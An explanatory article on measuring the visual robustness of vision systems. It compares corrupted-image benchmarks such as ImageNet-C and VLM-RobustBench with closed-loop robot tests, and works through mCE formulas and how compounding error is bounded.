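# Measuring Visual Robustness: Closed-Loop Tasks and Corrupted-Image Benchmarks

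## Two ways to test a vision system under bad viewing conditions

Computer vision systems extract information from images. A system may label a photograph, find the pedestrians in a street scene, or steer a machine using images from its camera. Most are neural networks, which are programs trained on many examples, often clear pictures. In use, rain, fog, glare, dirt and darkness can degrade the images. Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its images get worse.

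Researchers measure visual robustness in two main ways. They can damage a fixed collection of images, pass them to the system one at a time and count the wrong answers. Or they can let the system act while its camera view is bad and count the tasks it fails to complete. In the second test, the system changes its own view as it moves, so its earlier actions help determine which images it sees later.

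### Rain on the lens

A camera with water on its lens can be tested in both ways. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensing at places where roads cross railways, describes how raindrops on a lens alter the camera's focus and blur parts of the image. Testers rarely wait for rain to produce this effect. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a dataset of artificially damaged driving images, imitates it in software with a directional blur shaped by a pattern of droplets. The blur softens detail and lowers contrast but preserves the layout of the scene.

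A corruption changes an image without changing the correct answer. A blurred photograph of a television, for example, still shows a television. Severity is the strength at which a corruption is set. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the widely used ImageNet-C collection, gave every corruption five severity levels, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). The designers chose these levels, so level 3 blur does not necessarily do as much harm as level 3 fog, and neither corresponds to a reading on a weather instrument. Severity can also be set in physical units. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a tool for testing software that works out a camera's position from its images, sets rain at between 3 and 200 millimetres an hour.

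"Perturbation" is a broader term than "corruption" and covers any change that a tester makes to images, timing, scene or actions. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a set of tests for robot arms, includes cameras that deliver their images late and pairs of cameras whose views contradict each other. It also includes scenes where a container that is normally open is shut, so the arm has to open it before putting anything in. The shut container is a perturbation but not a corruption, because it changes what the arm should do. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Hendrycks and Dietterich, for instance, reserve "perturbation" for very slight image changes, and check whether the system's answer stays the same from one slightly altered image to the next.

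### Naming the object

A classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. The tester gives it a photograph of a television with the rain blur added. The classifier scores every label on the list, and the label with the highest score counts as its answer. The tester marks the answer right if it matches the label already on file for the undamaged photograph. Any other answer is marked wrong, so "window" gets the same mark as "goldfish".

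A corrupted-image benchmark is a fixed set of damaged, labelled images. The system's answer to one image has no effect on the next, so the tester could shuffle the images or split them among many computers and get the same share of wrong answers.

### Reaching the object

The same blur can also be applied to the camera images of a small wheeled robot that has to find a television in an apartment it has never entered. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) simulates this kind of test. One of its image corruptions, "spatter", imitates dirt and water droplets on the lens and is taken from Hendrycks and Dietterich, so the classifier and the robot can be tested on the same corruption.

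The input is again a damaged camera image, along with the kind of object to look for, here a television. The output is an action: move 25 centimetres forward, turn 30 degrees left or right, tilt the camera up or down, or stop. The simulator carries out the action, renders the view from the robot's new position, blurs it too, and passes it back. This repeats until the robot signals that it has arrived or has used 300 steps. The attempt succeeds only if the robot stops within one metre of a television and has it in view.

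A system's policy is the rule or network that turns its observations into its next action. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) describes the policy of a robot that learns by imitation as predicting what the human demonstrator did next, given what the cameras and joint sensors show now. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), a study of how mirrors affect robots, states the usual rule that an episode ends when the task terminates or its budget runs out.

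The success rate is the fraction of episodes in which the robot completes the task. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* averages the success rates across tasks, giving each task equal weight. A success rate means little without a definition of success. As *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, points out, 90% with retries is not the same as 90% on the first attempt, and a report should also include the time limit and whether anyone helped the robot.

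In a closed-loop test, the system's actions take effect and determine what its camera captures next. The test can run in a simulator or on a physical machine. The tester does not score individual actions, so a wrong turn at step 12 does not affect the result if the robot turns back in time. But the wrong turn can also lead into a corridor where every view is unfamiliar and the robot makes further mistakes, which is called compounding error.

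Suppose two robots start from the same doorway under the same blur. One turns towards the television early and has it in view for most of the episode, while the other heads for a dark window and spends its steps in the wrong corner of the room. The two robots have to cope with quite different images, even though the tester gave them identical conditions. A state is the whole situation at one moment, including where the robot is and which way it faces, and the state distribution is how often each state occurs. Whoever assembles a corrupted-image benchmark fixes this distribution in advance, but in a closed loop it depends partly on the policy. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a proposal for reporting such tests, treats it as a separate complication that the system under evaluation helps to produce the data used to evaluate it.

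### Scoring actions on a recording

In a closed-loop test, the action that the system selects should change its next observation. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) lists this requirement first in its checklist for experimenters. A moving camera is not enough to meet it, and many tests of robots and self-driving cars do not meet it because they run on recordings.

In the rain example, a person steers the robot to the television by remote control while the robot logs every camera image and command. Later, the tester blurs the images and feeds them to a policy in their original order. The policy outputs an action for each image, and the score depends on how much that action differs from the person's. This is an open-loop test because the policy's outputs never change its later inputs. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes the procedure as replaying a fixed record and scoring each of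 the robot's actions against it.

An open-loop test therefore falls between the classifier's test and the robot's. It scores actions, which are closer to the robot's job than object names are, but nobody carries the actions out. Suppose image 40 shows the television off to the left, and the person turned left there. The policy, working from a blurred view, outputs a right turn. The tester records one error, but image 41 still shows the view after a left turn, so the policy doesn't have to recover from its mistake.

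In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the difference in terms of state distributions. An open-loop test scores a policy on situations that an expert's behaviour produced, while a closed-loop test scores it on situations that its own behaviour produces. For the robot in the rain, the expert's situations are easier in at least one respect, because the expert never got lost. The recording therefore has no views from the wrong corner of the room, and the test doesn't show whether the policy could find its way out of there. Cowling adds that demonstrations always show the task already under way, so some kinds of failure never appear in the recording.

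Open-loop scores can also be too harsh. If the person passed to the left of a table, a policy that goes right loses marks even when that route works just as well. *WorldToken* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, makes this point about robot arms, where a recorded action may be only one of several valid approaches, timings or ways of recovering from a slip.

### The worst damage and the best system

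People use all of these tests to find out which kind of damage is worst for a given system and which system is best under damage, and they often conflate the two questions. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) treats them separately. It first compares how a new background, extra toys on the table and an unfamiliar object to handle affect one policy. It then compares several policies under each of these changes.

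The separation matters because a test can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. Take some invented numbers. Three robots attempt a task 100 times under each of three corruptions, with these success rates in per cent:

| | Rain blur | Fog | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot A | 71 | 52 | 30 |
| Robot B | 70 | 54 | 29 |
| Robot C | 72 | 53 | 31 |

Noise is clearly the worst of the three corruptions for every robot. We can't tell which robot is best, because chance could easily produce gaps of one or two points in 100 attempts. If the robots had instead scored about 80, 55 and 30 under every corruption, their ranking would be clear and the corruptions would be tied.

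Psychologists know the same tension from tests on people. In the Stroop task, which *Reliability and statistical power* uses as its example, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and naming blue ink takes more effort when the word is "red". Experimenters can show this effect even with a small group. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, argue that tasks like this become popular because people differ little on them, and that these small differences make a task poor at telling people apart. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* takes up the problem for tests of human eyesight. Similarly, if a corruption hurts every robot vision system by the same amount, the test shows the corruption's effect very clearly but is almost no help in telling the systems apart.

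The scoring rule can also affect a test's results. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of one reference network on the same corruption, because fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. This makes it fairer to combine several corruptions into one score when comparing classifiers, but it removes much of the information about which corruption is hardest.

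There may be no single best system. If robot A handles rain badly and robot B handles camera noise badly, B may be the better choice for a wet loading yard and A for a dim warehouse, where noise is the bigger problem. An overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each condition gets.

All this limits what a comparison between the two kinds of test can show. Testing one robot under seven corruptions is enough to check whether a corrupted-image benchmark and a closed-loop test rank the corruptions in the same order. It provides no evidence that a better classifier makes a better robot, because testing that would require several classifiers and several robots built on them. *Physical AI* makes a similar distinction about an experiment that ran the same disturbances in simulation and on hardware, noting that the two sets of results can agree on how one policy responds to the disturbances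 without agreeing on how different policies rank.

### Three standards for comparing the tests

The tests can be compared by what they reveal, by how well they match real use, and by whether other people can repeat them.

When a model mislabels a blurred television in a corrupted-image benchmark, only its recognition has failed. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of how researchers build such tests, points out that a failed episode in a closed-loop task may come from poor recognition, a bad plan, clumsy movement or a fault in the simulator. But a closed-loop task can show whether a recognition mistake matters to a robot that can move closer and get a second view, which the corrupted-image benchmark can't.

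Ecological validity is how closely a test matches real use, in both its viewing conditions and its tasks. For example, digital blur may or may not resemble the effect of water on glass, and a delivery robot may need to avoid hitting a television but never need to name it.

Corrupted-image benchmarks are easier to repeat than closed-loop tests. Anyone with a copy of the damaged images can rerun the classifier's test with the drops in exactly the same places. Trials on physical robots give the most faithful evidence about a policy, according to *Critical Interval MSE* (2026), a paper on cheaper substitutes for them, but they are expensive and hard for other laboratories to reproduce. Some designs try to get some of both advantages. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving test, replays the recorded paths of real traffic while a simulator generates new views for the car under test, so the car's actions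 change what it sees. However, the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths even if the car pulls out in front of them.

Exact repetition does not guarantee a sound measurement either. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* warns that a scoring program can run perfectly reliably and still reward a shortcut. If every photograph of a television in a collection also showed a sofa, a classifier could score well on images corrupted by rain by recognising sofas, and it would get the same high score every time.

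## How a corrupted-image benchmark produces its score

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test classifiers that choose among 1,000 labels. To build ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich ran each photograph in ImageNet's validation set, which is reserved for checking trained networks, through programs that damage images. Most later corrupted-image benchmarks follow the same procedure but often change the formulas, which makes their scores hard to compare.

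### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

ImageNet-C has fifteen corruptions in four families:

| Family | Corruptions |
| --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the fifteen corruptions imitates something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise looks like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, and zoom blur appears when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Elastic distortion stretches or squeezes small patches of the image. Each corruption has five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. The programs that apply the corruptions also add some random variation, so no two photographs have the same fog cloud.

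Developers may train a network on the clean ImageNet photographs and any other data, but they should not train it on the fifteen corruptions. If they do, they should disclose it. The rule is meant to test networks on damage that is new to them, since people cope easily with new damage, such as an unfamiliar Instagram filter. Developers may still use cropping, mirroring and some other distortions, such as uniform noise, in training.

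ImageNet-C has four extra corruptions for tuning a method before the real test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. The usual ImageNet-C score excludes these four, including the spatter that ROBUSTNAV applied to its robot's camera.

### From wrong answers to one number

The tester first measures the share of clean images that a network f gets wrong, written E(f, clean). Then come 75 more error rates, E(f, c, s), one for each corruption c at each severity s. For each corruption, the tester adds up the errors at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The result is the corruption error, or CE:

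CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) ÷ Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen CEs, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being much harder than others. AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of the images with Gaussian noise but only 56.5% of the brightened ones.

A network with few errors on clean images will tend to have a low mCE even if damage hurts it badly. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the clean error first, at every severity:

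Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ (E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)) ÷ Σₛ (E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean))

The average over the fifteen corruptions is the relative mCE.

This invented example uses only two corruptions and replaces AlexNet with a fictional reference network. Under fog, model A mislabels 36, 46, 56, 66 and 76% of the images at the five severities, which adds up to 280. The reference network's errors are 64, 72, 80, 88 and 96%, which add up to 400. Model A's CE for fog is therefore 280 ÷ 400, or 70%. The table shows the average error over the five severities, which gives the same ratios.

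| | Clean error | Fog error | Brightness error | mCE | Relative mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 40 | 80 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 20 | 56 | 36 | 65 | 85 |
| Model B | 34 | 60 | 45 | 75 | 60 |

Model A's CEs are 70% for fog and 60% for brightness, so its mCE is 65. Its accuracy drops by 36 points on fog and 16 on brightness, while the reference's drops by 40 and 20. The ratios are 90% and 80%, so Model A's relative mCE is 85. Model B's CE is 75% for both corruptions, so its mCE is 75. But its accuracy drops by only 26 points on fog and 11 on brightness, which are 65% and 55% of the reference's drops, so its relative mCE is 60.

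A has the better mCE, but B has the better relative mCE. A is still the better choice for labeling foggy photographs, because it makes fewer mistakes in fog. B's better relative score means only that fog raises its error rate less.

This happens with real networks too. ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, has a better mCE (76.7 against 84.7) but a slightly worse relative mCE (105.0 against 103.9). Both relative scores are above 100, so both networks lose more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that progress between AlexNet and the ResNets had made classifiers more accurate but barely changed their robustness.

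### Counting changed answers

ImageNet-P, the companion collection, turns each photograph into a short sequence of more than 30 frames. There are ten kinds of sequence. In one, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. In others, it slowly rotates, tilts, changes size or gets brighter.

The network labels each frame, and the tester counts how often the label differs from the one before. For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is:

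FP = number of label changes ÷ (m × (n − 1))

Noisy frames have no natural order, so in noise sequences the tester compares each frame with the clean first frame instead of the previous one. A network's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten kinds of sequence. When the picture slowly changes size, ResNet-18 changes its answer in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames, compared with 23.5% for AlexNet, so ResNet-18's flip rate is 66%.

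This formula doesn't use the correct label, so a network that gave every frame the same label would get a perfect score of zero. Flip rate and mCE can also rank networks differently. VGG-19, another older classifier, has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8).

In the 2019 paper, ImageNet-P comes closest to a test over time, but it is not a closed loop because all the frames exist before the test starts.

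### Traffic scenes

Researchers soon applied the same procedure to object detection, where a system has to locate objects as well as name them, and then to the 3D perception of self-driving cars. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested 33 models, most of which combine the images from a car's cameras into a single view from above. Their benchmark, RoboBEV, has eight corruptions at three severities. Six are familiar kinds of damage, such as fog, darkness and motion blur. Of the other two, one drops frames and the other switches off two, four or five cameras, depending on the severity.

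Because a detector's output is rarely just right or wrong, RoboBEV uses the nuScenes detection score, which combines how many objects the detector finds with how accurately it estimates their position, size, direction and speed. RoboBEV computes mCE by treating one minus this score as the error and using the detector DETR3D as the reference. It also reports retention, the score under corruption divided by the clean score.

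Sparse4D has the best clean score of the camera-based detectors in the benchmark, 0.544 against DETR3D's 0.422. But it retains only 55% of that score under corruption, while DETR3D retains 71%, so Sparse4D's lead disappears and both score about 0.30. A version of SOLOFusion with almost the same clean score as Sparse4D (0.538) retains 65%, so a high clean score does not necessarily mean a drop as large as Sparse4D's.

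A year earlier, Dong, Kang and colleagues had built a larger set of 27 corruptions at five severities for *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. It covers cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. On the nuScenes driving data, the four camera-only detectors lost 45% to 57% of their clean precision. Detectors with lidar, alone or with cameras, lost less than 20%.

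Both teams called their corrupted version of these data nuScenes-C. DETR3D loses 46% of its clean score on Dong and colleagues' version and 29% on RoboBEV's. The two versions use different corruptions and scoring metrics, so both figures can be right, but neither is a general measure of DETR3D's robustness.

### Questions about pictures

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven such models with 49 kinds of image change. It applied 42 of these at three severities and the other seven, such as flipping the image or inverting its colours, either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. Some of the seven are not strictly corruptions, since mirroring a picture can change the right answer to a question about left and right.

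They also asked the questions with no image at all. The difference between accuracy with a clean image and accuracy with none is what they call visual gain, and they divide each model's losses by it. They call the result relative corruption error, a name that Hendrycks and Dietterich and Dong and colleagues had already given to two other formulas. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with clean images, 60% with damaged ones and 30% with none, and a reference network loses 40 points to the same damage:

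| Version | Divides the 20-point loss by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | the reference network's loss (40) | 50% |
| Dong and colleagues | the model's own clean score (80) | 25% |
| Saxena and colleagues | the model's visual gain (80 − 30) | 40% |

All three measures are reasonable, but readers learn very little from a paper that reports "a relative corruption error of 25%" without giving the formula.

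*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces digital damage with physical causes of difficulty. Its roughly 7,200 examples show the kinds of scenes a robot might face, with transparent or shiny materials, odd viewpoints, bad lighting, or cluttered or partly hidden objects. Some of the images were difficult to begin with, and others are edited versions of easy ones.

### Recent scores

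These VLM-RobustBench results cover the largest model tested in each of four open-weight families. The questions come from MMBench, a general test of image understanding. Gemma-3-12B is the reference for mCE. The last column gives the loss under the worst of the 133 settings.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Worst loss (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 62.9 | 29.4 |
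| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 78.2 | 33.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 92.0 | 29.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 100.0 | 32.1 |

The best classifier in the 2019 paper, ResNeXt-101, had an mCE of 62.2 on ImageNet-C. Qwen3-VL-30B's 62.9 is close to this only by coincidence, because the images, the task and the reference network are all different.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored highest of the 16 models tested on RoboStressBench, with 58.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%, and both companies have released stronger models since. The testers limited every answer to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have lowered the scores of models that reason in writing before answering.

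These overall percentages mix robustness with general ability, since many of the difficult scenes have no easy version to compare them with. The edited pairs do allow that comparison, and on them the Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%.

### Isolating a cause

The great strength of these benchmarks is that they isolate the effect of one kind of damage. The tester takes a photograph, adds the damage in measured steps and records how the model's answers change. The object, camera angle and background stay the same, so any rise in errors comes from the damage. The isolation isn't quite perfect in ImageNet-C, whose images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every noisy image also contains a little compression.

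Separate results for each corruption can also explain a surprising total. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran images through a noise-removal program before passing them to ResNet-50. They expected an improvement, but mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest this was probably because the program also smoothed away fine detail in images without noise, which outweighed the gains on noisy ones.

Measuring each severity level can also show that the levels don't match how much a corruption harms a given model. In VLM-RobustBench, the mildest frosted-glass blur did more harm on average than the stronger versions. It lowered the models' MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while a strong reduction in brightness, which looks much worse to a person, lowered them by 1.6. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is because the models cut an image into small patches, and glass blur scrambles detail within a patch while a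 change in brightness doesn't. They did not test this explanation directly.

Corrupted images take little effort to produce. RoboBEV contains 866,736 of them, and no one had to drive a car through fog or unplug a camera to get them. Testing takes more work as the number of settings grows, so to cover all 133, Saxena and colleagues used only a fifth of the questions in each of their two question sets.

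### Training on something similar

The ban on training with the test corruptions is hard to apply because it doesn't cover distortions that merely resemble them. Uniform noise, for example, is allowed and looks much like the Gaussian noise in the test. A developer could train on it to improve a network's results on the three noise corruptions without making the network better at handling damage unlike any it was trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that fitting a model to the test corruptions leads researchers to overestimate its robustness. They also cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types.

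Similar training does not always improve the score. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained a ResNet-50 to give the same answer for an image with and without uniform noise, and mCE got worse at every setting they tried. Even the results on noise did not improve.

Dong and colleagues' results suggest that a detector's training data can overlap with the corruptions used to test it. PointPillars, a detector that uses only lidar, fell from 78.4 to 36.5 in simulated snow on KITTI, an older driving dataset, but only from 27.7 to 27.6 on nuScenes. Dong and colleagues think this is because the nuScenes recordings include bad weather such as rain, so the detectors had already learned to deal with it. This can't be the whole explanation, because DETR3D, which relies on cameras, fell from 34.7 to 5.1 in simulated snow on the same dataset. Still, two detectors with the same corruption score may have seen very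 different conditions in training, and the score is hard to interpret without a list of those conditions.

### The pull of clean accuracy

ResNet-50 mislabels 23.9% of clean images and about 32% of brightened ones, so roughly three quarters of the errors counted in its brightness score would occur without any change in brightness. This is why mCE mostly follows clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in 3D detection, as did Xie and colleagues with RoboBEV.

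The 2019 paper reports some exceptions. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a better mCE (73.4 against 76.7). It passes each layer's output to many later layers, and larger networks of this type did better still.

Switching to retention or points lost creates the opposite problem, since a weak model has little to lose. The highest retention in RoboBEV, 77%, belongs to a detector with a clean score of only 0.26. On RoboStressBench's edited pairs, the InternVL3.5 models lost only 0.1 points, falling from 10.0% to 9.9%, but this small drop does not show that they are robust. The simplest remedy is to report the clean and corrupted scores side by side so readers can calculate the measure they need.

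### What an average leaves out

The mCE gives each of the fifteen corruptions the same weight, so frost counts as much as JPEG compression, even though JPEG compression is far more common in real images. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average performance over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in the real world. Equal weights at best roughly approximate those frequencies.

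An average can also hide large losses in a few settings. Across all 133 settings in VLM-RobustBench, Qwen3-VL-30B loses an average of about 1.7 points on MMBench, but it loses 29.4 in the worst setting. Only five settings reduce its accuracy by more than a tenth of the clean score, so they hardly affect the average. The worst of 133 results is always partly due to chance, but chance alone does not produce a 29-point loss on 869 questions. If a product alters its images in one of those five ways before passing them to the model, its developers can't use the average to predict the model's accuracy.

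Repeated questioning shows a similar gap with undamaged images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and more than half of the questions include a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four variants right on each of four tries.

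Some of that fall comes from requiring every try to be right. A model that was right 99% of the time, independently on each try, would get all sixteen tries right only 85% of the time. But across the models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three variants in only 11 of 324 attempts combined. Average accuracy for the group was still 79%.

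Requiring every try to succeed also widens the gaps between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trails OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points under that requirement. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so these figures overstate how often models fail on everyday questions. The images weren't corrupted, so the comparison with corruption benchmarks is an analogy. Still, it suggests that those benchmarks could report results better by giving both the average and the share of photographs that a model labels correctly under all fifteen corruptions.

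### Answers that do not need the image

A model can also get a good score under corruption because it hardly uses the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Xie, Kong and colleagues checked for this with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about driving scenes. They gave twelve vision-language models the questions with clean images, with images damaged in 15 ways, and with no images at all. Another language model graded the answers out of 100. The "planning" questions ask what the car should do, and the "behaviour" questions ask how it will move next.

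| | Clean | Corrupted | No image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
| InternVL2-8B, behaviour | 54.6 | 40.8 | 20.1 |
| People, behaviour | 69.5 | 54.1 | not tested |

In the first two columns, rain, darkness and broken cameras barely change GPT-4o's scores, apparently because it makes little use of the image. With no picture (third column), it does nearly as well on planning and better on behaviour. The people's scores show that the damage was severe enough to matter. InternVL2-8B clearly relies on the image for the behaviour questions, so it does worse on them when the image is bad.

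A model can answer without using the image because the questions contain clues and traffic is predictable. An object mentioned near the middle of the picture is probably a car, and probably going straight ahead. In the dataset that DriveBench draws on, "going ahead" was the right answer to 78.6% of the behaviour questions. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but a fluent guess could still get a good grade from the language model that marked the answers. The models they tested are from GPT-4o's generation, and newer ones may rely more on the image.

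The no-image condition takes almost no extra work to add, and it would reveal the same problem in other benchmarks. In VLM-RobustBench, seeing the picture adds an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions. The small Qwen3-VL-4B gains just 7 points from the images on MMMU-Pro, and it scores on average about half a point higher with damaged images than with clean ones, a difference of two to three questions out of 532.

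## What changes when actions determine the next image

In a closed-loop test, a wrong turn can lead the robot to views that are harder or easier to read. A short calculation shows how this affects the score and why a system that gets fewer frames wrong can fail more often.

### Two averages in one notation

Both kinds of test average something over situations. Let x be a situation, which is a photograph in a benchmark and a state in a closed loop. Let ℓ(x, f) be 1 if system f responds wrongly to the corrupted image of x, and 0 if it responds correctly. For a classifier f and a fixed collection D, the error rate is

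err(f) = mean of ℓ(x, f) over x ~ D

where "~" means "drawn from". This is the E(f, c, s) of ImageNet-C for one corruption at one severity.

For a robot, let π be the policy and T the number of steps in an episode. Here π includes the damaged camera as well as the network, so the same network behind a clean lens counts as a different policy. If a water droplet stays in one place on the lens, its position is part of the state. Each step has a cost C(x, π) between 0 and 1, and dₜ(π) is the distribution of states at step t if π has chosen every action so far. The expected total cost of an episode is

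J(π) = Σₜ [mean of C(x, π) over x ~ dₜ(π)]

If a failed episode has a total cost of 1 and any other episode has a cost of 0, J is the failure rate, or one minus the success rate. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses almost the same notation.

The formula for err uses the same collection D for every classifier, whereas in the formula for J the policy appears in both the cost and the distribution of states. Replacing the network or blurring the camera therefore changes both the actions the policy takes and the states it encounters.

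### What a mistake costs

The performance difference lemma connects single mistakes to J. Let π* be an expert, such as a person with a clear view. Let Aₜ(x, π) be the extra cost of letting the robot choose the action in state x at step t, with the expert taking over from the next step, compared with letting the expert take over at once. Then

J(π) − J(π*) = Σₜ [mean of Aₜ(x, π) over x ~ dₜ(π)]

The proof compares runs in which the robot acts first and the expert then takes over. Let J₁₂ be the expected cost if the expert takes over after step 12, and J₁₃ the expected cost if the expert takes over after step 13. In both cases the robot chooses the first 12 actions, so step 13 begins in the same mix of states, d₁₃(π), and the expert acts from step 14 on. The runs differ only in who acts at step 13, so J₁₃ − J₁₂ is the mean of A₁₃ over those states. Adding up these differences for every step,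 from a run that is all expert to one that is all robot, gives the lemma.

Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the performance difference lemma in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* for tasks that never end, with later rewards counting for less. A proof by Ross and colleagues contains the version for a fixed number of steps, and the lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* gives that version as an exercise.

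In words, closed-loop loss weights each error by how often the robot reaches that situation and how much the error costs there. Here is an invented robot whose blurred camera causes trouble in two places. The costs are in percentage points of failure:

| | Steps per run | Wrong actions | Cost of one wrong action | Added failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open corridor | 80 | 10% | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |
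| Doorway | 2 | 5% | 50 points | 5 points |

The robot makes eight mistakes per run in the corridor and one every ten runs at the doorway, but the doorway accounts for 5 points of the 5.8-point increase in the failure rate. A benchmark with images from both places would make the corridor look like the robot's weak spot, because its error rate is twice as high there.

The lemma holds for any two policies, so the robot and the expert can swap roles. The states then come from the expert's runs, the loss from each mistake is calculated with the robot continuing afterwards, and the total is the same. Recorded frames therefore contain the right situations for computing the closed-loop loss, provided the tester knows how much loss each mistake causes. But that amount now includes the loss from all the robot's later mistakes, and measuring it usually requires running the robot.

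### Wrong frames in a row

Ranking systems by failed runs can reverse their ranking by per-frame error, even when actions have no effect on the images. Suppose a run has 100 frames and fails after three wrong frames in a row. System A gets 2% of frames wrong, each independently of the others. System B gets about 1% wrong, but its errors come in streaks of five, and a streak starts with probability 0.002 per frame.

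The chance that A gets three particular frames in a row wrong is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. Such a triple could start at any of the first 98 frames, so A fails in at most 98 × 0.000008 of runs, or just under 0.08%. B fails if a streak starts in any of those 98 frames. The chance that none does is 0.998⁹⁸, or about 82%, so B fails in about 18% of runs, more than 200 times as often as A, even though it has half as many wrong frames.

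In the lemma's terms, a wrong frame does no harm if a perfect system takes over immediately afterwards, unless the previous two frames were also wrong, in which case the whole run fails. A rarely gets two frames wrong in a row, and when it does, it still has a 98% chance of getting the next one right, whereas B is certain to get it wrong.

Counting changed answers, as ImageNet-P does, would not reveal the problem either, because B also scores better on that measure. A's scattered errors make its answer change between about 4% of pairs of neighbouring frames, while B's answer changes in only about 0.4% of pairs.

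If a single wrong frame were enough to ruin a run, B would do better than A, which would fail in 87% of runs while B would still fail in only 18%. So converting frame error into a failure rate requires knowing how the task responds to errors and how the errors cluster. Sensor noise that changes with every frame tends to scatter errors. A droplet that stays on the lens for several seconds can easily produce a streak of errors, because successive views are similar and the system is likely to misread them all.

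### How far mistakes can multiply

In the streak example, the images were fixed in advance. When actions change the images, errors can also compound. *Robots That Take Initiative* gives a simple model of this in its appendix, where each error raises the later error rate by a fixed amount. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by two percentage points after each error, a robot makes about 3.1 errors in 100 steps on average, instead of 1.

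Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a robot that learns by copying an expert. Suppose the robot picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The square comes from the swapped form of the lemma. The robot can leave the expert's path at any of T steps, with an average chance of ε per step. Once off the path, it may never get back and can lose up to 1 on every remaining step, so one mistake can lose it at most T. Multiplying the three gives T × ε × T, or εT².

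Ross and colleagues cite an example of this growth by Kääriäinen, in which a system predicts a sequence one item at a time. Given the correct previous item, the system errs with probability ε. If it uses its own previous output instead, it can make T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2 mistakes on average over T items. For 100 items and an error rate of 1%, this is about 29 mistakes, compared with 1 when the system is given the correct previous items. The same count results if one error makes every later item wrong until a second error happens to correct the sequence.

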